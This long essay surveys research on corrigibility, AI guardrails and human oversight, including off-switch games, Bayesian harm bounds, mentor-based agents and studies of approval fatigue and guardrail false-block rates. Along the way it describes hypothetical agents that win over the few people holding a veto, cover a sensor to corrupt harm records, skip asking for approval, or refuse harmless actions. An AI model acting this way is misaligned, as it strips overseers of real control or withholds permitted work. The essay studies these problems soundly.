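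Suppose that no copies of the company's files exist, but an unlucky run of evidence has lowered the probability of this theory from 10 per cent to 0.55 per cent. The deferring machine uses expected utility, which gives an improbable theory little weight. It stops asking the manager below 2.7 per cent, so it deletes the files. The guardrail that uses the average has a threshold of 5 per cent, so it allows the deletion. The pessimistic guardrail blocks the deletion because it gives full weight to a theory until its probability falls below a cutoff, and 0.55 per cent is still above that cutoff.

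This protection depends on Bengio and colleagues' assumptions. The first is realizability, which means the true theory must have a prior above zero. Otherwise, δ times the prior would be zero.

The set of theories must also be countable, meaning its members can be listed, as computer programs can. Each program can then have a prior probability above zero. The possible biases of a coin include every number between 0 and 1, which is too many to list. A smooth prior gives each exact bias a probability of zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. Other results show that the posterior can still concentrate around the true bias under extra conditions, but they don't give the same guarantee.

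The right value for the cutoff, α, depends on the prior of the true theory, which is unknown, so a cutoff that looks strict can exclude most of the candidates. Suppose a predictor has 1,000 equally probable theories, ranked in arbitrary order because they are tied, and α is 0.01. The rule keeps a theory only if it contributes at least 1 per cent of the running total, so it keeps the first 100 and drops the other 900. If each theory is equally likely to be true, the guardrail starts with a 90 per cent chance of having excluded the right one. For 95 per cent confidence, α would have to be below 0.00005.

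The evidence must also come from the world as the true theory describes it. In the earlier example, the true theory is about harm that happens, and its rival is about harm that somebody records. If an agent falsifies the record, the data start to favour the rival, and the true theory can drop out of consideration. Bengio and colleagues point out that if α is small enough, both theories probably still count when the agent first tries this. If the true theory treats tampering as harm, the guardrail can block that attempt before it corrupts the evidence.

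### When the truth is missing

If no theory in the set is true, the machine can become confident as it learns without being accurate. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and a predictor that considers only two theories: that the coin favours heads, or that it favours tails by the same margin.

Suppose one theory gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives tails an 80% chance. Each head then multiplies the odds of the heads theory by four, and each tail divides them by four. When heads are five ahead, the heads theory is 1,024 times as probable as the tails theory. But the coin is fair, so the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, and there is no limit to how large it gets. The predictor therefore keeps switching between being almost certain that the coin favours heads and almost certain that it favours tails.

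Now suppose an action does harm if the next toss is tails, and a pessimistic guardrail with a cutoff of 0.01 blocks any action whose bound on risk is above 30 per cent. While both theories count, the bound is 80 per cent and the guardrail blocks the action. Once there have been four more heads than tails, the tails theory drops below the cutoff and the bound falls to 20 per cent. The guardrail then allows an action whose true risk is 50 per cent. Over a long run, the lead is rarely close to zero and favours heads about half the time on average, so the guardrail allows the action about that often.

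With independent data, the posterior generally moves towards whichever theories best predict the observations. In the coin example, two theories tie for best. Even when one theory is clearly best, it may be a poor guide to danger, because theories are judged only on how well they predict what the predictor observes. A theory could predict a factory's daily output almost perfectly and leave out the leak that is poisoning the river.

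A guardrail can still be safe without the true theory in its set if another theory there predicts at least as much harm. The tails theory did so until it dropped out. This is a practical reason to choose a small α, but the theorem protects only the true theory's place in the set, so a false theory that predicts enough harm could still drop out. Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds from partial explanations, which could also remove the need for any single theory to describe the whole world correctly.

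Both designs therefore need realizability. The guardrail's version is at least easier to make sense of, since the world presumably works in some particular way, whereas a person may not have a utility function at all. But the guardrail also has to interpret "harm", and any confusion in people's values can affect that interpretation.

### Who can still act

When a deferring machine is confident and wrong, it overrides the person who objects. The same system judges the action, carries it out and decides whether to leave the off switch working. A guardrail that makes the same mistake lets another system's action through. If the guardrail is the goalless predictor that Bengio wants, it gains nothing by hiding the mistake or keeping itself running. People can replace it or lower its threshold as soon as they notice.

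That is an advantage for refusal as long as people get the chance to notice. If the guardrail fails to stop an agent from disabling its own off switch, the outcome is the same as if a deferring machine had overridden people. A guardrail judges actions but leaves the power to act with the agent behind it, which may have a fixed goal and strong reasons to resist correction.

Even an agent with a benevolent goal can have a reason to prevent a human veto. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. To such an agent, a veto is only a risk of being interrupted. If its goal is human welfare, it won't kill people, but it can still gain by ensuring that they never use the veto, for example by winning over the few people who hold it.

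Clark's argument depends on the overseers being few. Suppose ten people oversee a machine that serves ten million, and the machine counts everyone's welfare equally. Even if controlling the overseers completely ruined their lives, total welfare would fall by only a millionth. On Clark's simplifying assumptions, the machine would gain by controlling them if that secured more than a millionth of its goal. The overseers would then keep their formal authority but have no real power over the machine.

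Clark says the conclusion reverses for an agent that is uncertain of its objective, under the conditions of the off-switch papers. He also distinguishes an agent's doubt about its goal from doubt about its competence. A machine might know exactly what people want and still value their oversight because they catch its mistakes. Deference could then continue after the machine has learned what people want. But a machine can also learn how often it makes mistakes, and if it comes to make fewer than its overseers do, this reason to defer weakens too.

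*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the task as keeping power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves. An incentive that weakens as the machine gathers evidence does not do that by itself. It may still help while machines know little about what people want, which is also when designers have the most errors to find.

### Safety that doesn't depend on doubt

A third group of designs is meant to make machines accept correction however much they know. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) first considers a machine that maximises a single stream of reward. The machine can switch itself off, which gives zero reward forever, or tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the normal maximum. Nayebi proves that no single reward function makes such a machine meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions for accepting correction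 in every world of this kind.

Nayebi's alternative gives the machine several separate utilities in a strict order. The machine compares its options by the safety utilities first and considers the task only when options tie on those. No amount of success at the task can therefore make up for resisting shutdown, as in the ranking that Benavoli and colleagues proposed for explicit shutdown commands. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that Nayebi's design does not need uncertainty about preferences. The paper's own model of human oversight does not rely on such uncertainty either, and its machine does not try to learn the human's reward function.

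The order is fixed, so learning more about people's wishes does not weaken it. The land-managing machine would let the residents switch it off even if it knew for certain that they wanted a wood and were about to plant a garden by mistake. This answers the objection from fully updated deference.

Ranking obedience first doesn't answer all of Carey's objections. The designers still have to define shutdown correctly, and a machine that confuses the shutdown action with another one will fail however high obedience ranks. A strict ranking also means the machine must choose a plan with a one-in-a-billion higher chance of keeping the switch working over any plan that does more good, unless the designers decide how small a difference to ignore.

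## What each design asks of the humans around it

A machine that defers needs a person it can reach, who knows enough about the proposal to judge it and is right often enough to be worth waiting for. A guardrail needs people to define harm and set its thresholds in advance, and to supply data that show when harm occurs.

### When following orders is the worse choice

In the off-switch game, the human answers a single yes-or-no question. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer interaction, in which a human repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions and the robot decides each time whether to comply. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows how much each feature of an action matters, so the robot has to infer this from the orders. The human is noisily rational, so some orders are mistakes.

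Suppose a person prefers either coffee or tea, and orders the drink they prefer four times in five. An obedient robot brings the right drink 80 per cent of the time, however long it works for them. A second robot tries to infer the preference, starting from even odds. Each order quadruples the odds that the person prefers the drink they ordered. If they order coffee four times and then tea, the odds are 64 to 1 that they prefer coffee, so the second robot ignores the fifth order and brings coffee, with a better than 98 per cent chance of being right.

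Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on its posterior estimate of the human's preferences never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot obeys every order. If the human makes mistakes, it does better than the obedient robot, but only because it sometimes disobeys. As it learns, it gets closer to following an order only when that order is the best one available. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot became less obedient over time while its advantage over the obedient robot grew. When the human made more mistakes, the robot learned more slowly but had more to gain in the end.

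This assumes the robot's model of the human is right. Suppose a person usually orders coffee but switches to tea late in the evening because coffee keeps them awake. A robot whose model leaves out the time of day will treat the evening orders as mistakes and bring coffee. When Milli and colleagues removed features from the robot's model, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that simply obeyed.

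Adding irrelevant features, such as the colour of the cup, instead made the robot obey more, presumably because it had more ways to explain an unexpected order. It still did better than the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

The robots in these simulations acted on whichever preferences best fitted the orders so far, ignoring any prior. Such a robot has two properties that a fully Bayesian robot lacks. It follows the first order as long as some set of preferences would make that order the best choice, and it takes the same actions even if its designers have misjudged how error-prone the human is, provided the errors follow the noisily rational pattern.

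The check for bad models that Carey criticised relies on the robot obeying its first orders. In the simulations, a robot that obeyed its first ten orders while testing its model did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were missing.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The case for disobedience is strongest when the human makes many mistakes. But a robot that expects many mistakes will also dismiss good orders that its model cannot explain, so when the human has poor judgment, the design relies more on the designers having left nothing out of that model.

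### A rational person who lacks a fact

Bypassing a person who never makes a mistake can still be worthwhile if the machine has information the person lacks. This cannot happen in the original off-switch game, because the human has all the information the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation, but keeps the rational human, the shared payoff and the absence of any penalty for asking.

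In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and an AI assistant has code for the job. Only the person knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which of the two versions the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code made for 1.0 | Code made for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Person has 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
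| Person has 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

The −5 is a crashed computer, while the −1 is code that fails without doing damage.

Suppose the assistant always asks. A person with version 1.0 faces an even chance of 3 or −5, which averages −1, so they stop the code. A person with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or 5, which averages 2, so they allow it. Across both versions, always asking is worth 1.

When the assistant has code made for version 1.0, the person's answer is wrong on either system. With version 1.0 they stop code that would have worked, and with version 2.0 they allow code that fails. Asking about this code has an average payoff of −0.5, compared with 1 for running it at once. When the assistant has code made for 2.0, the person's answer is always right. The assistant therefore does best by running 1.0 code without asking and asking only about 2.0 code, which raises the average payoff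 from 1 to 1.75.

Even an assistant whose only goals are the human's, and whose human is perfectly rational, avoids its off switch half the time. If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, it could ask every time, and the average payoff would be 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows, or the machine can pass on everything it has observed, then the machine can always defer without loss. If the machine knows everything relevant that the human knows, including what the human wants, it never needs to defer.

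Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the machine consult the human less often. Garber and colleagues show this in a version of the game with three operating systems and two types of code, where all combinations are again equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Person has 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Person has 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Person has 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of their version number, the assistant does best by always asking. The person allows the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the person can see the whole number, the assistant does best by running code A without asking and asking only about code B. The person then stops code B on version 1.0 and allows it on the others, and the average payoff is about 1.33. Always asking would yield only about 1.17, because a person with version 1.0 would stop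 both A and B, and a person with version 1.1 would allow both.

A machine may also ask less if designers give it less information, let it send a wider but still limited range of messages, or restrict what the human can tell it. In one construction, a single extra message turns a machine that always asks into one that almost never does.

If the human and the machine both play their best strategies, more information or communication never lowers the average payoff. But this requires the human to work out what the machine's decision to ask reveals. If the human ignores that clue, extra information can make the result worse, so the machine could have a reason to withhold information. Many people may ignore the clue, since Garber and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that players who cannot coordinate beforehand reason only a step or two about each other.

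Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human may do harm even when it raises the payoff the human and the assistant share, because the payoffs may not capture everything the human cares about. Suppose code made for 1.0 would erase the disk of a computer running 2.0, but the assistant's table still values this at −1. A person who knew about the danger would have stopped the code, but the assistant never asks. Garber and colleagues leave open how often real situations resemble their examples, and their game lasts only one round.

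*The Oversight Game* has a more hopeful result about how much an overseer needs to know. In one simulation, an agent crosses a grid that contains lava, and the overseer doesn't know where the agent is going. When the agent asks for help, the overseer picks at random among the moves that avoid the lava. With training, the agent learned to ask when it was near lava, and it reached its goal without touching any. An overseer can therefore be useful without much expertise if they can recognise danger. The overseer in the file-deletion game can't recognise it, because the danger depends on something only the assistant can see.

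### How carefully people review requests

Coding agents often rely on their users to review their actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent's request gave the user too little information. Such requests show the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

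Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, measured how often people catch a dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, which used 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

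The testers had none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its classifier. Anthropic found that ordinary users approve 97 per cent of requests. That is consistent with the experiment's result, but it isn't enough on its own to show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless.

Suppose the office manager in the earlier storage example matched these typical rates, catching 13.6 per cent of harmful deletions and wrongly stopping 3 per cent of good ones. Before the search, deleting the folder at once is worth 5 and asking is worth about 5.3, so the machine asks. But asking only lowers the chance of losing the records from 10 per cent to 8.6 per cent. If the manager gets tired and catches only 5 per cent of harmful deletions, asking is worth about 4.9, and a machine with this information would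 delete the folder without asking.

People do better when a request describes the consequences in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed each action individually. In another, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

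| | Approve each action | Model screens first | Write rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules failed mainly because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control. The results are somewhat tentative because Yan assigned the later recruits only to the rule-writing group, and after a correction for multiple comparisons, the only difference that remained statistically reliable was between that group and the group that approved each action.

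Professionals report similar habits, so inexperience alone doesn't explain them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of agent action, including running destructive commands and reading files containing passwords or other secrets. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67 per cent among the others, which is not a reliable difference.

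Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot show that awareness makes people less careful, but it gives little reason to expect that warnings would lead to closer review.

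Asking people for fewer, broader approvals might help. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, but only 3 per cent of its requests to carry out single actions. They may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but they at least seem to read it.

### What people must tell a guardrail

People have to specify which events a guardrail should count as harm. In their 2025 research plan, Bengio and colleagues write that it appears impossible to formally state the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. They compare the problem to writing laws without loopholes.

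Their guardrail therefore weighs several interpretations of "harm" along with its theories of the world, so its posterior includes doubt about what the word means. In the earlier example, where a company's assistant proposes to sell customers' addresses, there was a 30 per cent chance that "harm" included loss of privacy. Suppose the system learns that staff recorded an earlier leak of phone numbers as harm. The chance that they would do so is 90 per cent if loss of privacy counts and 10 per cent if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that loss of privacy counts rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 per cent. The average harm estimate for selling the addresses rises by the same amount.

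Only evidence about what people regard as harmful can change this probability. The system could learn everything about the trade in addresses and still not know whether the company minds. People have to supply that evidence, but Bengio and colleagues consider labeling enough examples by hand impractical. They suggest training a system to turn statements in ordinary language into precisely defined events, with a probability for each possible interpretation. A language model could also judge which outcomes are harmful, though they warn that its judgments might be unreliable.

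Yan tested a simple version of this kind of translation, in which a language model read descriptions of software tools and sorted the tools by what they could do, such as deleting or spending. In a simulation, a rule that banned one type of action let through 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4 per cent of those it should have allowed. The descriptions were honest, so the test didn't show how well the model would sort deliberately mislabelled tools.

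People also have to choose the harm threshold, C, because data can show how likely harm is but not how much risk is acceptable. The right value depends on how many actions the agent takes. Suppose it takes 1,000 a day for a year, and its owner wants to keep the total risk of harm to 2 per cent. If half of that is allotted to δ, the chance that the true theory drops out of the plausible set, then C has to be about one in 36 million. Few people have an intuition for a risk that small, but designers can calculate C once and lower it if the agent starts acting more often. The plausibility cutoff, α, is harder to set because it depends on the prior probability of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory that is.

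Yan's participants left 81 per cent of their rules at "ask", whereas designers must choose a value for the threshold C. Designers have more time and expertise than somebody supervising a travel booking, but they choose one threshold for many users, who may differ in how much risk they would accept.

### Harm that nobody records

Even with a perfect definition of harm, the system has to learn about harm from records, which can be wrong. Suppose a predictor learns from a chemical plant's log of leaks, which a sensor records. One theory defines harm as a leak, and another defines it as a leak that appears in the log. The theories agree about everything else, and each starts with a probability of 50 per cent. As with Bengio and colleagues' theories of actual and recorded harm, the predictor cannot distinguish the two using accurate records, so both stay at 50 per cent for as long as the sensor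 works.

Suppose the agent running the plant covers the sensor, so a leak goes unrecorded. An empty log that day had a probability of 1 per cent under the leak theory and 99 per cent under the log theory. The probability of the leak theory, which is true, therefore falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, and then to about 0.01 per cent after a second unrecorded leak. The predictor has updated correctly, but because the records are false, it has become almost certain of the wrong theory.

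As before, the guardrail's best chance is to block the first attempt. With α at 0.004, the pessimistic guardrail will block it if covering the sensor counts as harmful under the leak theory. A guardrail that averages across theories is less dependable. If the prior had favoured the log theory by 99 to 1, the average harm estimate would have been about 1 per cent, and an averaging guardrail with a 5 per cent threshold would have let the agent go ahead. The pessimistic one would still have blocked it, since the leak theory's 1 per cent is above the cutoff. After two unrecorded leaks, the true theory would be below the cutoff in either case, and neither guardrail would block a third.

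A guardrail that checks an agent's actions cannot stop a sensor from rusting or a manager from deciding not to log small leaks, so people have to keep the records accurate for as long as the system learns from them. Current practice is poor, since only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

### Which burden grows faster

As machines become more capable, deference will become harder because they will propose more actions and have more information about each one. Every extra request uses some of the reviewer's attention, which in Anthropic's experiment had largely run out after 50 requests. Each request also requires more explanation, because deference has no downside only if the person receives all the relevant information the machine has. A short summary can't guarantee that, and Garber and colleagues' results show that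 a machine with a limited ability to explain itself may make even fewer requests than one that can't explain itself at all.

Extra actions add little work for the people maintaining a guardrail, because the same definition of harm applies to every action, and designers can adjust C with a line of arithmetic. Greater knowledge is more of a problem, because a capable machine may find ways to cause harm that nobody thought to include in the definition, or that people don't recognise and so never record. The work of defining harm grows with the variety of possible harms rather than the number of decisions, so it should grow more slowly than the work of reviewing every proposal. But a mistake in the definition affects every action of that type until somebody notices, whereas a reviewer who misses one dangerous request may catch the next.

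A guardrail that refers doubtful cases to people would bring back some of the burden that deference places on them. They would get fewer requests, but this may not make them more careful. In Yan's experiment, the screening model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants and did not ask them about eight of the others. They still approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group that had to review every action.

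## What stopping costs, and when it is not safe

People switch off safeguards that get in their way. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files described earlier, the user had let the agent act without asking. How long a safeguard stays on therefore depends partly on how much it inconveniences its users.

### The price of a question

In the off-switch game, asking carries no penalty. If a request takes up somebody's time, the robot should ask only when its deference incentive, Δ, is greater than the resulting loss, as with the penalty in the signalling game. In the original hotel example, Δ is 8, so Rob should ask Alice unless interrupting her causes a loss greater than 8. When he is 90 per cent sure she wants the hotel, Δ is 0.5, and a phone call at a bad moment could cause a loss that large.

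The time people spend reviewing requests adds up when a machine acts often. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each request when they reviewed every action. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 requests a day would take somebody more than two hours a day to review.

As in the storage example, designers can make a machine ask more often by programming it to treat its evidence as weaker than it is, but this makes the machine less valuable. The loss is clearest when the machine has to choose what to propose. Suppose Rob can offer Alice one of two hotels. On average, customers value the first at 20 and the second at 10, with a standard deviation of 30 for each. Rob also has a noisy signal of Alice's own preferences, which puts the first at 10 and the second at 30, with a typical error of 15. Bayes' rule gives this signal a weight of 30² / (30² + 15²) = 0.8. If the designers program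 Rob to assume a typical error of 60, the weight drops to 0.2. The table assumes that Alice is a perfect judge.

| | Error set at 15 (correct) | Error set at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Rob's estimate for the first hotel | 12 | 18 |
| Rob's estimate for the second hotel | 26 | 14 |
| Hotel Rob proposes | Second | First |
| Rob's deference incentive (Δ) | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| What the proposal is really worth to Alice | 26.1 | 13.4 |

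Rob now has much more reason to ask, but he asks about the wrong hotel. Alice can turn it down, but she can't accept a hotel he never mentions.

With more options, the exaggerated error is more likely to change which one ranks highest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that it is probably harder to give an AI a reason to accept oversight when its decisions are complex. This is a problem for relying on deference in a system like a coding agent, which chooses among an enormous number of possible commands.

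### Fears that no evidence can remove

The pessimistic guardrail loses more than this, because it refuses outright. In the bandit experiment, a low plausibility cutoff left the agent with little reward, and in the storage example the company lost the whole gain from deleting its old files. People might accept such losses if they shrank as the system learned, but some may never shrink, because a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action. Bengio and colleagues list this as the first open problem in their 2024 paper.

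In a hypothetical factory, nobody has ever opened valve 7. Opening it is safe, as the true theory predicts. A rival theory is identical except that it predicts an explosion if the valve is opened. If this exception takes ten extra bits to write down, the rival starts with 1/1,024 of the true theory's prior. The theories differ only about valve 7, so this ratio stays the same until somebody opens it. Even if the data rule out all other theories, the rival keeps a posterior of about 0.1 per cent. With the plausibility cutoff, α, at 0.0005, the rival still counts, so the pessimistic harm bound for opening the valve is 100 per cent. Opening the valve once without an explosion would refute the rival, but the guardrail never allows it.

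A guardrail that uses the average would put the risk at 0.1 per cent and probably let somebody open the valve. It can also get stuck blocking actions, but only if the alarming theory is probable enough to push the average over the harm threshold.

Meeting the safety theorem's conditions makes the problem worse, because they require a very low cutoff. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down and δ is 5 per cent, an alarming exception can take roughly 100 extra bits and still count for ever. A computer needs about that much space to store the words "open valve 7", so there is room for an exception about almost any untried action somebody could name.

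It is dangerous to cure this by letting the system try things and see what happens, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) showed in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They considered agents that are guaranteed to eventually perform optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, since it might always have missed something better. They proved that, as a result, every event either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to cause. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

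The proof assumes that no course of action brings almost perfect reward forever, which seems reasonable. Much research on learning agents avoids the problem of dangerous exploration by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. Some mistakes, such as causing an explosion in a factory, can't be easily undone, so Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving the exploring to a mentor. In a simple simulated environment with a weak mentor, their agent did better than both the mentor and the agents that explored for themselves.

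### A pessimist with a mentor

Bengio and colleagues also suggest that a mentor could remedy overcaution. They cite *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes an agent that pursues reward but plans for the worst case.

The agent holds many models of the world. It selects them in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until together they cover more than a fraction β of the total probability, such as 99 per cent. It then finds the lowest reward each plan would bring under any of the selected models, and picks the plan for which that reward is highest. Raising β adds models and makes the agent more cautious, much as lowering α does for the guardrail.

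Before each action, the agent decides whether to let the mentor choose instead:

1. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posteriors.
2. It calculates X, the reward it would expect if that mentor acted in that world.
3. It calculates Y, the worst-case reward of its own best plan.
4. It draws a random positive number, Z, and hands over to the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is zero.

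Rewards here run from 0 to 1, and Z might be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If X is 0.8 and Y is 0.3, the mentor takes over when Z is below 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Once the agent has learned enough for Y to reach 0.75, the chance falls to 2.5 per cent.

Unlike the reviewers in the previous section, who approved almost everything, a mentor chooses the action instead of approving someone else's. Cohen and Hutter note that a person may fail to recognise a dangerous plan even if they would never arrive at it by accident themselves. The drawback is that the mentor has to be able to do the job, which takes more time and skill than clicking "allow".

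Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of calling on the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, so such an event will happen only if the mentor causes it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even know about it, as long as it is simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

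The safety proof relies on the same kind of model that kept valve 7 shut. For any such event, the agent has a model that matches the true one until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event, this model's probability is a fixed fraction, c, of the true model's. As long as it is among the top models, any plan that starts by causing the event has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore picks another plan or, if every plan has a worst case of zero, calls the mentor. By the earlier argument about share prices, the chance that the agent ever breaks this rule is at most (1 − β) / (c × w), where w is the prior of the true model.

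This protection doesn't distinguish disasters from harmless new actions. The agent will probably leave valve 7 alone as long as nobody else opens it. If the mentor opens it and nothing bad happens, the agent can drop the alarming model and start using the valve itself. The agent thus becomes useful again by deferring to the mentor, so the system again depends on a human who knows which new things are safe to try.

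It may also need a β extremely close to 1. If w is 1 per cent and c is 1/1,024, a 95 per cent guarantee requires a β of about 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model is already fairly probable when the agent takes over. If that raised the true model's probability to 50 per cent, 1 − β could be 50 times larger.

The agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter have not proved that it would outperform human mentors in more complex settings, but they expect it to, because people often overlook patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real.

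The theorems assume that the true model is among those the agent considers, so this design needs realizability too. The results about reward hold only in the long run and don't limit how many times the agent will call the mentor before then. The exact calculation is also intractable unless the set of models is very simple. The paper shows that extreme caution and usefulness are compatible in principle, but an engineer would still need to find an approximation that keeps both.

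### How often current guardrails block harmless actions

Guardrails already in use or under test are mostly language models and simpler classifiers that don't use an explicit set of theories. Their error rates are weak evidence of how an ideal Bayesian guardrail would perform, but they show what is lost when guardrails refuse today.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, tested guardrails for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Human annotators labelled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The 49 actions that came from ordinary runs of a standard set of desktop tasks were all labelled as allowed, so any block was a mistake. Gemini 3 Pro Preview blocked none, GPT 5.1 blocked 12.2 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked 26.5 per cent. These models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

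An error rate of 12.2 per cent adds up over a task with many steps. If the errors were independent, a ten-step task would have only a 27 per cent chance of avoiding a wrongful block. An agent can often try another way after a block, and Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan allowed two more attempts at each step.

The agent also attempted 45 complete tasks that contained a hidden hazard. In one, it had to clear a user's YouTube history without deleting the rest of the browsing history. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini as the guardrail, it still completed 28 safely, because the guardrail made one unsafe run safe but halted another run that had been safe without it. The guardrail also halted one unsafe run.

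Other studies report a wide range of rates. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tested assistants that use software tools, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested simulated robots, and *Parallax* (2026) tried 50 ordinary software-development actions on one system at two security settings.

| Study | What the guardrail wrongly stopped | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan | Ordinary steps on a computer | 0% | 26.5% |
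| *TACT-Bench* | An authorised action, permanently, in a harmless session | 0% | 8.1% |
| *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* | Safe robot tasks, for two of the guardrails | 2.7% | 26.8% |
| *Parallax* | Legitimate development actions | 0% | 36% |

The studies count different things, so the rows are not a ranking. The gap within each row is more informative because it shows how much the results depend on the guardrail and its settings. In *Parallax*, 14 of the 18 wrongful blocks came from a classifier trained to spot malicious text, not to judge actions. That is a poor choice of tool, and a better one could reduce the errors without making the system less strict.

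Many other false alarms happen because an action looks dangerous out of context. *StepGuard* (2026) examined 307 false alarms and found that 44 per cent involved harmless uses of sensitive tools. The robot guardrails raised more false alarms when checking a detailed plan than at an earlier stage, perhaps because words for physical actions sound riskier on their own.

Sometimes stopping only delays the work. In *TACT-Bench*, the stricter guardrail held up 175 authorised actions until the assistant completed a step such as asking for confirmation, and then let them through. It never approved another 147, and 100 of the 101 sessions containing them failed. In *AgentGuard* (2026), 55 of 300 guarded runs by a coding agent lost some harmless work, and the main difficulty was getting the agent to continue with the rest of the task after a block. Automatic checks can also be slow, and one of the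 robot guardrails increased response time about twentyfold.

Loosening a guardrail reduces wrongful blocks but lets more harm through. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) found that a threshold high enough to avoid every false alarm missed 75 per cent of unauthorised actions with one language model and 62.5 per cent with another. Similarly, in *OSGuard*, a different guardrail built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly blocked only about 4 per cent of the ordinary steps, but it recognised 21 per cent of unsafe actions, compared with 48 per cent for the first version.

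Guardrails don't always reduce the number of tasks an assistant completes. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes an assistant for everyday errands that completed 70 per cent of its tasks without guardrails and 71 per cent with them.

### When stopping does the damage

So far, the worst result of stopping has been a missed benefit, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation can kill the patient.

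The off-switch game can represent harmful stopping even though it gives switching off a value of 0, because only the differences between options matter. If abandoning an operation is worth −100 and finishing it is worth −10, then U, the value of finishing relative to stopping, is 90. A rational human who knows both figures will let the robot finish, and the theorem still holds. The game is less realistic when the human doesn't know what stopping will do, or when waiting does harm whatever the human decides, as it does if a patient is bleeding while the surgeon considers the robot's request.

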